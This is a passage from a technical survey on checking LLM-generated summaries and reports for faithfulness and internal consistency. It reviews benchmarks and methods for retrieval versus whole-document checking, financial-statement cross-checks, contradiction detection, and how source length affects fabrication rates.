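On legal opinions, the same chunks raised one checker's score by eight points and lowered the other's by 14. There were only 50 legal summaries, so some of the difference may be chance, but the results don't support a general rule for splitting documents. These sources were also fairly short, averaging between 700 and 4,400 words. Anyone who changes the chunking should test it with their own checker and documents.

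### Giving the checker the whole source

A model that can read the entire document doesn't depend on a search or on chunk boundaries. A test on company filings shows that whether it does better in practice depends on the model.

For *FinDVer*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2024) had financial experts write 2,400 claims about 523 quarterly and annual reports, which average about 40,000 tokens and 40 tables each. Much of the task is finding the evidence, because a typical claim rests on two to four separate paragraphs or tables. The experts made false claims by altering true ones so that the evidence contradicted them. The models read either the whole report or the ten passages that a search ranked highest, joined in their original order.

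| Model | Ten retrieved passages | Whole report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 67.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4% | 66.9% |

GPT-4o did better with the whole report, while most of the small models did better with retrieved passages. When given the whole report, two of the small models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

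The best search found only 52% of the evidence the experts had marked. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o exactly the marked evidence, its accuracy was 83.0%, almost the same as with the whole report, so the report's length barely reduced the model's accuracy. The remaining errors had other causes, such as misread tables and faulty calculations. Two experts who checked a sample of 60 claims averaged 93.3% accuracy.

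A plain keyword search found less of the evidence than the embedding search (46%), but two of the four large models tested did better with the keyword results. Keyword search is good at finding exact names and unusual terms, so it makes sense to run both searches and combine the passages.

These are all 2024 models, and current ones can accept much longer inputs. *FinDVer* also has only two labels, "entailed" and "refuted", so it doesn't test whether a checker can recognize a claim the report never addresses.

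*LongNovel* (2026) compares the same two procedures on newer models and longer sources. The models judged whether summaries of extracts from novels contained errors. The extracts were 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. In the retrieval version, the researchers split each summary into pieces of 75 characters and matched each piece with a passage from the novel. A summary passed only if every piece passed.

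With sources of 64,000 tokens, retrieval raised GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy from 81% to 83% but cut DeepSeek-V3's from 68% to 51%. This is probably because splitting a summary into many pieces gives a checker more chances to raise a false alarm, as using the lowest sentence score does. A more accurate checker can make more separate decisions before false alarms become a problem. The test at this length used only 100 summaries, so GPT-5.2's gain could easily be chance, but DeepSeek-V3's drop is too large to be chance.

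When models read the whole extract, some did worse as it got longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 76% at 16,000 tokens to 67% at 100,000, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 79% to 83%. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable verdicts on the two longest sets and sometimes wrote a new summary of the novel instead. An evaluator should count unusable verdicts separately, as with checking code that fails to run.

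### Smaller models that read long sources

Using a large model to read every source in full is often too slow for a live service. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reduces the work by retrieving five chunks of 15 sentences each and trying a small entailment model first. If that model is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports the claim, the claim is accepted. Otherwise a large model decides. This saves money on easy claims, but if the small model wrongly accepts a claim, no later step reviews it.

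Another option is to train a small model to read more text. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) raises an encoder's input limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The encoder, a type of model that classifies text instead of writing it, reads the source, question and answer together and marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Checking an input of 16,000 tokens takes about 32 milliseconds.

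They tested the extended model on 337 answers about documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, after using a language model to insert unsupported statements into half of the answers. The extended model's recall was 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a model limited to 8,000 tokens. Its published F1 score of 0.50 implies a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

The shorter-context model processed only the beginning of 95% of the inputs, so the comparison does not show that reading a whole document is better than checking it in chunks. Oddly, that model also judged fewer statements unsupported. The paper's explanation is that the evidence lay outside the part the model could read, but missing evidence should make more statements look unsupported.

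A large input limit doesn't guarantee that a model can connect distant passages, either. In a separate test, the extended encoder had to predict a hidden word from an earlier mention. It did so reliably when the two were up to about 2,000 tokens apart but struggled beyond 4,000. The two passages about the Millbrook factory would be much further apart than that.

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, kept a short-text encoder but changed how chunks are combined. Their model converts each chunk of the source and the summary into a list of numbers. A further layer learns which chunks matter and produces one verdict for the whole summary. Unlike a rule that keeps the highest score, this layer can in principle combine evidence from several chunks. Because the model compares words only within a chunk, splitting 5,120 tokens into ten chunks cuts the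 number of word-to-word comparisons by about 90%.

The test used summaries of book chapters, which averaged about 5,100 tokens. GPT-4o had added an invented sentence or reversed an existing one in 52% of the summaries. The model checked almost 19 summaries a second, over 20 times as many as GPT-4o mini. Its recall was 73.2%, but its precision was 54.5%, hardly better than the 52% a checker would get by flagging every summary. The paper also reports a balanced accuracy of 67.2%, but the precision and recall imply about 53%, so the figures can't all describe the same verdicts. The model is fast, but this test gives little reason to trust its verdicts. The model also doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, so a person would still have to check the whole summary.

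### Why absence is harder to establish than contradiction

A checker needs only one passage to show that a claim contradicts its source, but it has to rule out every passage to show that nothing in the source supports the claim. A checker that uses retrieval can't do this, because it reads only a small part of the source.

A checker with the full text is still more likely to accept a claim that the source doesn't address than one it contradicts. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a benchmark called PARCEL from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Its 3,396 claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to explain what a case decided. The decision supports about a quarter of the claims, contradicts about half, and does neither for the remaining quarter, which are labelled "not found". Seven models that were given each decision in full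 accepted, on average, 15.4% of the not-found claims as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones.

| Model | Not-found claims accepted | Refuted claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.8% | 4.4% |

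Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average rate for not-found claims is 9.9%, still more than twice the rate for refuted ones. The two rates are almost equal for Gemini 3 Flash, so the weakness is avoidable. But that model may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz also used it to collect the example notes they based the claims on.

The models did worst on claims that mention a relevant earlier case the decision never cites. They classified 72% of these correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B classified 24% correctly. But they detected 97% of the claims that changed a condition in a legal rule, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of".

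One cause is that models fill gaps with information from their training. Most of them accepted a claim that a case involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision doesn't contain this description, but it cites section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as not found because the models had to supply the statute's meaning, though a lawyer might well accept it. Checkers therefore need an explicit rule about how much outside knowledge they may use, or two careful reviewers will reach different verdicts on the same claim.

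The safest rule for checking a summary of an annual report is to accept a "supported" verdict only if it includes a quotation that code can find in the source, as in Guan and colleagues' method, because a model that relies on memory will have nothing to quote.

Names and numbers allow a more direct test, because code can search a whole document for them in seconds. If a summary mentions 1,900 shops, the checker can search for "1,900", "1900" and "nineteen hundred", and then for every mention of shops, stores or outlets. If the figure doesn't appear, it might still be a sum of regional totals, so the passages about shops should go to a strong model or a person. If there are no such passages either, the checker can reasonably mark the claim "not found".

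## Checking whether a document agrees with itself

Some errors become visible only when a reader compares distant parts of a document. If page 4 of the Harrow Foods report gives the 2024 profit as $31.0 million and page 70 gives it as $30.1 million, at least one figure is wrong. This check needs no other source, so it also works on a long report written by a language model, even if the documents behind the report are no longer available. It doesn't show which figure, if either, is right, and it misses any error that the document repeats throughout.

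### How financial statements fit together

Financial statements are the easiest place to start, because accounting rules set fixed relationships between many of their figures. The balance sheet lists what a company owns (assets) and owes (liabilities) on one date, and the difference, called equity, belongs to its owners. The income statement shows how revenue and costs led to the year's profit, or net income. The cash flow statement shows why the company's cash rose or fell. Retained earnings, a line on the balance sheet, are past profits that the company has kept.

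The examples below are for Harrow Foods, in millions of dollars.

| Relationship | Example | Why a correct report may seem to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets equal liabilities plus equity | 310.0 = 135.0 + 175.0 | The equity line leaves out the minority owners of a subsidiary. |
| Net income is the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement | 31.0 = 31.0 | Only one of the figures includes those minority owners' share. |
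| Cash from operations, investing and financing adds up to the change in cash | 48.5 − 30.2 − 14.1 = 4.2 | Exchange rates changed the value of cash held abroad. |
| Closing cash in the cash flow statement matches the balance sheet | 26.6 = 26.6 | The cash flow statement includes cash that the company can't freely spend. |
| Retained earnings grow by net income minus dividends | 159.0 − 140.0 = 31.0 − 12.0 | The company bought back some of its shares. |
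| Opening cash equals last year's closing cash | 22.4 = 22.4 | The company restated last year's figures. |

A checker that knows the relationships but not the exceptions will flag correct statements.

### Testing models on altered statements

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, tested whether models can tell correct statements from altered ones. The benchmark contains simplified balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements from 43 large US companies. Each faulty case has one altered number, and the errors fall into four groups:

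- arithmetic errors, in which a line or subtotal no longer fits its total
- cross-statement errors, such as a net income that differs between two statements
- year-over-year errors, such as a prior-year balance that no longer matches this year's opening balance
- magnitude errors, in which any visible figure changes by a set amount, to test sensitivity to size.

For the first three groups, Panda raised or lowered the number by 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. For Harrow Foods' net income of $31.0 million, the smallest increase would give about $31.2 million and the largest $37.2 million.

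Nearly 98% of the 1,985 generated cases contain an error, so a checker could score well on them by flagging everything. Panda compared language models on 105 cases, 43 clean and 62 with errors, using a prompt that included a checklist of relationships to work through. Fourteen models completed the test, along with a program that applied 15 fixed rules. The balanced accuracy in the last column is calculated from the published results.

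| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 100% |
| Rule-based program | 51.6% | 0% | 68.1 | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 60.8 | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 76.3 | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 65.6 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 75.2 | 52.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 71.1 | 51.7% |
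| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 74.4 | 51.5% |
| Seven other models | 100% | 100% | 74.3 | 50.0% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. The seven in the last row, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every statement they were given.

Those seven still got a higher F1 (74.3) than the rule-based program, which raised no false alarms. Because 62 of the 105 cases contain errors, flagging everything gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 59.0%. The rule-based program is well ahead on balanced accuracy, which, unlike F1, rewards correctly passing a clean statement. Anyone reporting a consistency test should give the false positive rate on clean documents next to F1.

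Claude Sonnet 4 classified all 105 cases correctly, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every case. A checker therefore needs retesting whenever its underlying model changes, even if the new model is generally stronger.

### Why models flagged correct statements

Cisco's clean statement lists cash, receivables and inventory, which add up to $18.2 billion, but gives total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consists of items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement leaves out. GPT-4.1 added the three listed lines correctly and reported the difference as an error.

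Panda read the explanations for all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found the same kind of mistake in 39. The model's arithmetic was right, but it treated an incomplete list as complete, so giving such a model a calculator would not help.

The prompt makes this mistake more likely. One item on its checklist is whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, and for Cisco they do not. Another is whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets, a sum that leaves out goodwill and every other long-term asset. The prompt also included an instruction to flag only genuine errors, but a model that followed the checklist literally would reject most large companies' accounts.

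Panda wrote a second prompt, which tells the model not to assume that the visible lines make up the whole total, but did not compare the models on it, so we can't tell how many of the false alarms better instructions would prevent. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement without the checklist, which suggests that the prompt is not the only cause, though evidence from one model is weak. In the main test, 73 of MiniMax's 108 answers were also not in the required format, so a keyword search had to extract their verdicts.

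The complete Harrow Foods report would include the missing lines, but a checker that retrieves only a few passages could still miss them. It should mark a total as wrong only if it can show that it has every line that belongs in the sum. Otherwise, it should mark the mismatch as unverifiable.

### Odd decimals

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is partly due to how Panda made the errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Some of the model's explanations mentioned the unusual decimals instead of a broken relationship between the figures.

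Panda repeated the test after rounding the altered figures to the precision of each statement. Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79.0% (it missed 13 of the 62 errors), though it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda did not run the rounded version on every model, so the main table compares models partly on their ability to notice formatting.

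Even the rounded cases may include errors that nobody could prove from the statement. Panda excluded cases in which the altered line was hidden, but a visible line can also be impossible to check. The visible lines in Cisco's statement already don't add up to the total, so their sum wouldn't reveal a 2% change to inventory. A careful checker would pass that statement or answer "not enough information", and the benchmark would count either answer as a miss. A model could also recognize a changed figure from memory, since its training data probably included the companies' filings.

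FinVerBench has one author, and its main comparison uses one prompt. It has only 43 clean cases, so even a checker that flags none of them could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 8%. The test is good evidence that models can mistake missing lines for errors, but its percentages don't predict how often they would do so on complete annual reports.

### What fixed rules can find

The rule-based program found all 24 cross-statement errors in the 105-case test, but only 8 of the other 38. The size of an error made little difference, because a rule catches any deviation in a relationship it covers and no other errors. On the full set, the program found 52.8% of the errors.

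The program raised no false alarms because of how the test was designed. Panda limited it to relationships that hold exactly in the clean data. When a company did not report a figure, Panda sometimes calculated it from others. Doubling the number of rules to 30 raised recall to 100%, but the program then flagged every clean statement too because, like the models, it was adding up incomplete lists.

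US companies use a format called XBRL to label the figures in their filings for computers. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that each XBRL filing includes a file specifying which lines add up to which totals. Code that reads this file doesn't have to guess whether a list is complete.

One benchmark uses real errors from XBRL filings, in 1,102 cases that average about 34,000 tokens. A committee that maintains quality rules for XBRL had already detected the errors automatically. In one task, a model had to find the reported value of an item and calculate what it should have been. The best of 13 models was right in only 13.9% of cases. When models had to find labels that were wrong for their figures, none succeeded in more than 13% of cases, even with 20 guesses.

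These scores probably understate what the models could do. Each answer was limited to 512 tokens, too few for a model that reasons at length before answering, and some models scored zero on two of the three tasks. GPT-4o reached 91.8% on the remaining task, which was easier because the model was told that two items had a faulty relationship and only had to choose among three descriptions of the fault.

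*FINAUDITING* shows that a language model is a poor replacement for rules that already exist. It can't show whether a model would catch errors that rules miss, because fixed rules found every error in it. For the Harrow Foods report, code should check every relationship whose components are all present. A language model can then look at the remaining cases, such as a total whose missing lines might be in a footnote.

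### Comparing statements with a second record

AuditBench gives the checker transactions as well as financial statements. To build it, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, combined 371 statements from large companies with invented transactions that add up to the reported figures. They then introduced errors by removing a row, changing a number, adding a false row or moving a row into the wrong category.

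GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 correctly classified every clean and faulty statement in AuditBench's tests. These models are much older than most of those in Panda's test, so ability can't explain the difference in results. In AuditBench, the model can compare each figure with a list of transactions that should produce it. A total that doesn't match its list is wrong, and the model doesn't have to decide whether lines are missing. The task is therefore closer to checking a text against its source than to checking whether a document agrees with itself.

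A model could also give the correct verdict without finding the error. In statements with a single error, GPT-4 identified the right row 73.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 41.8%. With several errors, these rates fell to 58.7% and 34.9%. A complete audit, which also required a correction and the relevant accounting standard, succeeded in 1% to 4% of cases, though an answer had to match the expected table almost exactly to count. A checker should have to identify the conflicting lines so that a person or a program can confirm the conflict.

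### Contradictions in long documents

Prose has no fixed list of relationships to check. A report can give a factory's opening date as March in one chapter and May in another, or give a director two different names. Li, Raheja and Kumar point out in *ContraDoc* that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, particularly when the two statements are far apart.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, included such errors in FinED-Bench. The benchmark contains 973 financial documents from 2025, mostly Chinese, with 4,123 inserted errors. The errors range from impossible dates, such as April 31, to misused financial terms and contradictions between paragraphs. To make some contradictions harder to find, the researchers joined paragraphs from distant parts of a document, such as the first and last, and had GPT-4o write an error into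 the combined passage. FinED-Bench leaves out balance sheets and income statements, so it covers material that Panda's test does not.

GPT-4o had the highest overall F1 among the models, 48.3, compared with 63.6 for people. On errors that required reasoning to detect, including contradictions, the gap came mainly from false alarms.

| | Recall on reasoning errors | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
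| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 28.4% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.6% | 40.7% | 29.1 |
| People | 44.0% | 84.6% | 57.9 |

GPT-4o found more of these errors than people did, but about seven in ten of its flags counted as wrong. The scoring makes the models look worse than they are, because a flag counts as correct only if it also names the right type of error. For example, GPT-4o correctly flagged an amount of waste measured in "square meters per day" but got no credit because it called this a format error instead of a unit error. But GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, since it wrote and filtered the errors itself. All the models tested are now old.

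Some supposed false alarms may also be real errors in the original documents. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 documents, which had a median length of 35,000 tokens. In one document, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 and the table beside it gives $38,813,163. The models had to list every inconsistency they could find, quote the passages involved and explain each conflict.

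GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted inconsistencies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. Experts then reviewed a sample of GPT-5's other suggestions and judged about 52% to be real inconsistencies that the documents' authors had missed. On 50 computational linguistics papers, two of the researchers judged 136 of 196 suggestions to be real. Counting every suggestion that didn't match an inserted inconsistency as a false alarm would therefore have greatly understated the model's precision.

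The financial experts also disagreed about what counts as an inconsistency. They initially gave the same verdict on only 58.8% of the suggestions and settled the rest by discussion. Test instructions should specify how to treat cases such as vague wording or a reference to the wrong table.

Recall was much lower on naturally occurring errors. In 45 financial reports with known errors, mostly wrong sums in long tables, the best models found only 7% to 11% of the errors. These errors involved an average of 19 passages or cells each, compared with about five for the inserted ones. This is another reason to leave sums to code and to be careful about applying recall rates from inserted errors to real ones. GPT-5 did better on research papers, finding the known error in 12 of 25.

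### Choosing which statements to compare

Comparing every statement with every other quickly becomes impractical. For a document with *n* claims, the number of pairs is:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A report with 400 claims has 79,800 pairs of claims to compare. A checker that wrongly flagged 0.5% of the consistent pairs would raise about 400 false alarms. Most of these comparisons are unnecessary because the claims are unrelated. For example, a statement about the dividend can't contradict one about a factory's opening date.

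One solution is to compare only claims about the same thing. The checker records the subject, quantity, period and unit of each claim, then groups the claims that match. If the 400 claims fall into 100 groups of four, 600 pairs remain, and the same error rate produces about three false alarms. The method works well for figures, because code can do most of the matching. It fails when the document uses different names for the same thing, such as "Millbrook" in one chapter and "our northern factory" in another.

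For material that is harder to reduce to records, *Lost in Stories* (2026) describes a method developed for long generated stories. A language model first searches the text for passages that are likely to conflict, using a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, facts, and style. It then compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records the quotations, their positions in the text, and the reason they conflict. For an annual report, the categories might be dates, people and their roles, amounts, and promises to shareholders. The checker can miss a contradiction if the first step doesn't extract both passages.

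Another way to choose pairs is to search for passages similar to a given claim. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* uses this approach on the whole encyclopedia, which has too many pairs to compare them all. Its system, CLAIRE, retrieves potentially conflicting claims and shows them to a person in context. Experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with its help in the same amount of time. This result doesn't show how reliable CLAIRE's own verdicts are.

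Lovering and colleagues avoided the choice by giving the model the whole document at once. This is simple and lets the model detect conflicts that no category covers, but nobody can tell which comparisons it made. Combining the methods is safer, because the grouped comparison covers figures and dates systematically and a single reading of the whole document can add conflicts that the grouping missed.

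A method that compares statements two at a time can't find every contradiction. Suppose one page says that Harrow Foods has three factories, and later chapters describe its factories in Millbrook, Denby, Ashford and Colne. No two of these statements conflict, but they can't all be true. To catch this, the checker has to collect all the statements about the factories and count how many factories they describe.

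Two statements in a document can differ without contradicting each other. One may be rounded, or may reflect a later event, such as the withdrawal of a dividend announced earlier in the report. The checker therefore needs the date and scope of each statement as well as its wording.

Text-only methods also miss conflicts with charts. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 inconsistencies from 353 machine learning papers. The most common kinds were mismatches between a figure and the text, and conflicts within a single figure.

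### Long generated reports

A model that writes a long report can contradict something it wrote earlier. *TVIR* (2026), which evaluates generated research reports, uses an LLM judge to count the contradictions in each one. The judge doesn't check whether statements are true, and it ignores citation problems and inconsistent terms, unless the terms lead to a direct contradiction about the same thing. These exclusions keep the count separate from other measures of quality, so a report with no contradictions can still be entirely false. Comparing two generators by their raw counts favours the one that writes less.

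An older method, used by Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, has a model write two versions of a sentence for the same place in a text, then checks whether they contradict each other. If they do, at least one must be wrong, which suggests that the model was guessing. ChatGPT's sentences failed this test 17.7% of the time, though that figure is long out of date. It also doesn't measure how many sentences contradict another part of the same text, because only one version would appear in the finished text.

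The method is useful when there is nothing to check a statement against. For ChatGPT, 35.2% of the contradictions involved statements that the researchers could not verify using online text. However, the method does not detect an error if the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

When a checker finds a contradiction in a generated report and the source is available, it should look up both statements in the source. If the source supports only one of them, the other is unfaithful. If it supports both, the figures may cover different periods or parts of the company, and the generator has left out the difference. The source may also contradict itself, in which case both statements are faithful but at least one is false, and the report should have pointed out the conflict.

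## Measuring how the length of the source affects error rates

Models often make more errors about longer documents, but length is rarely the only difference. On Vectara's leaderboard, for example, longer articles also allowed longer summaries. The cause matters in practice because giving the model ten relevant pages of an annual report instead of all 200 should reduce errors if length itself produces them, but not if people simply ask harder questions about long reports.

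### Changing only the length

A controlled test keeps the question and its evidence fixed and varies the text around them:

1. Write a question and mark the passages that answer it. For "How much did Harrow Foods' catering revenue grow in 2024?", these are the catering row of the revenue table and its footnote.
2. Make versions of the source at several lengths, such as 4,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, by adding other text around the evidence.
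3. At each length, place the evidence near the beginning, in the middle and near the end.
4. Include questions that no version answers, and tell the model what to reply in that case.
5. Ask the same questions at every length and compare the results question by question.

The added text should resemble the real source. Chapters from other food companies' reports contain revenue figures that a model could mistake for the correct one, while pages from a novel do not. The evaluator also has to check that the added text doesn't answer the question or contradict the evidence.

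Using the same questions at each length makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with a short source and 80 of 100 with a long one. If the two sets of questions are different, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points. If they are the same, and the model answered 11 questions correctly only with the short source and one only with the long source, the margin is about 6.5 points.

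An evaluator can also shorten a long source, but must keep the evidence. One of the tests in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) is BABILong, which hides simple facts about who went where in text from old books. When Arjmandi cut out the middle three quarters of each input, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31%. The cut left all the facts in place in fewer than 1% of cases, so the drop doesn't prove that models need long inputs. When Arjmandi removed only irrelevant text, GPT-5.5 scored 93% before and 95% after. Two weaker models also improved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 20% to 28%.

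Claude Opus 4.7 stayed level at about 73%. Arjmandi attributes this to the model already being at its ceiling, but on questions that require two facts, Opus scored 90% with no added text and 35% to 40% with inputs of 32,000 tokens, which suggests otherwise. Removing most of the irrelevant text from the longer inputs didn't help, so a few thousand tokens of it may be enough to lower accuracy. Each of these scores comes from only 20 questions.

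### When the model has already found the evidence

A model can find the right passage in a long source and still get the answer wrong. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took problems that models solve well in short form and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the evidence at the beginning and the question at the end. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

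The effect was much less consistent in commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics but only one on multiple-choice questions, and Gemini gained six points on mathematics. Claude 3.5 fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple choice. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to choose one. The published table gives Claude 3.5 identical figures on two different tasks, which suggests a copying error. All these models are old, so the experiment is more useful as a design to repeat than as an estimate for current models.

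Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from this copy in a new, short prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score on a long-document benchmark by up to 4%. To calculate a growth rate, for example, the model would first copy the two revenue figures with their headings, which would also give the checker a quotation to verify.

### Why finding one planted sentence is a weak test

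In the best-known test of long inputs, called needle in a haystack, a model answers a question about an unusual sentence hidden in a long text. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue into scripts of the sitcom *Friends*. In one, Monica tells Phoebe that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered all 26 questions about the snippets at every length, up to about 650,000 words.

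An annual report is harder than these scripts. The scripts contain only one plausible answer to the ice cream question, honey lavender, while the Harrow Foods report gives catering revenue for two quarters and two full years. The ice cream question can also be answered from one sentence without calculation. Every answer is present, so a model that never admits to missing information loses no points. Even 26 correct answers out of 26 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. McKinnon, who works at Google and tested a Google model, lists conflicting facts and multi-step reasoning as future work.

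The experiment was an attempt to reproduce an effect called "lost in the middle". As McKinnon recounts, Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 used facts at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than facts in the middle. A later paper, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), traces the effect to training. Training on tasks that require recall from the whole of a long text leads a model to favour the beginning as a side effect. Training on tasks that mostly require recall of the last part leads it to favour the end, and a model trained on both kinds neglects the middle.

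If so, different training should weaken the effect, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), a Hunyuan model had the most trouble with text planted 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but the problem shrank as the model trained on more long texts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model has or lacks this weakness.

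### Scattered facts and instructions not to invent

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, made the planted-fact test harder by scattering the facts and adding questions about missing information. They planted invented facts in Balzac's novels, which they condensed to the required lengths, and gave each model 30-question quizzes. Some questions asked for a planted fact, some for a conclusion drawn from the facts, and some for information that the text did not contain.

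In one experiment, the facts were together in a single paragraph. In another, ten facts were scattered through the text in nine different patterns. The table compares results from the two experiments at each model's maximum length. The averages for scattered facts are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Length in tokens | Facts stated, one paragraph | Facts stated, scattered | Conclusions drawn, one paragraph | Conclusions drawn, scattered |
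|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 81% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 79% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 both drew fewer correct conclusions when the facts were scattered, although Ebrahimzadeh and Salili describe them as robust. A test that keeps all its evidence in one paragraph will therefore make most models look better than they would on an annual report. The models read different amounts of text, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

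Results for single patterns are less reliable because each is based on ten facts. GPT-5 mini's output included all ten when they were spread evenly and none when one pattern concentrated them near the middle. The researchers call this a failure to handle dispersed facts and argue that it is separate from position. Position seems to explain GPT-5 mini's results better, since the evenly spread facts were more dispersed and none were omitted.

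They also tested an instruction that told the models to reply "not mentioned" when the text has no answer and ended with "Don't make it up." With this instruction, GPT-5 mini at its maximum length correctly handled 90% of the questions that the text did not answer, up from 73%. But the share of planted facts it stated fell from 89% to 72%, because it also declined questions that the text did answer. The other three models changed by no more than three points on either measure.

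The ordinary prompt instructed models to give "the most logical answer" when the text did not state one, and it did not offer the option of declining. GPT-5 mini got 27% of the questions with absent answers wrong, but some of these errors may result from following the prompt. A fairer test would let models decline in both versions and change only how strongly the prompt warns against making up answers.

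### Questions with no answer in the source

A model that declines every question never fabricates, so a fabrication test also needs questions that the source does answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses 800 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair are about the same paragraph, which answers only one of them, so the passage's topic and style can't explain a difference in how a model responds to the two. For Harrow Foods, an evaluator could pair a question about the number of factories, which the report gives, with one about the number of shops, which it doesn't.

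*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a similar mix with long documents, including an annual report. The model gets the whole document and five questions, one of which has no answer. The unanswerable question always comes last, so anyone copying the design should shuffle the order.

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) presents FailSafeQA, a benchmark that tests how a model responds when a user uploads the wrong annual report or when the upload fails and there is no document. A good answer points out the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 67% of cases with the wrong document and 51% with none. These average 59%, so the paper reports that the model fabricated information in 41% of tested cases. The 41% covers only requests that the model should have declined. With the right document and an ordinary question, 98% of its answers were acceptable.

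The type of request mattered too. When o3-mini should have declined, it declined 63% of questions but only 27% of writing tasks, such as a blog post about the company's results. The test included only about 37 writing tasks, but nearly all of the other 23 models showed a clear gap in the same direction. Fabrication rates from question answering may therefore understate how often models fabricate in summaries and reports.

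FailSafeQA does not measure the effect of length, because its 220 documents all have at most about 27,000 tokens and Kamble and colleagues did not vary their length. They work for Writer, which makes the model they ranked first overall.

### RIKER

Writing unanswerable questions by hand is risky, because the answer may be in a footnote that the writer missed. A method called RIKER avoids this by creating the facts before the documents:

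1. Fill a database with invented entities and facts about them.
2. Produce documents from the database using fixed templates, without a language model.
3. Generate questions from the same database, so that the correct answers are known.
4. Score the models' answers with code instead of an LLM judge.

Some questions can be answered from one document, and others require a count, total or comparison across several. A third group is about entities that don't exist or details that a document omits. The fabrication rate is the share of questions in this third group for which a model invents an answer.

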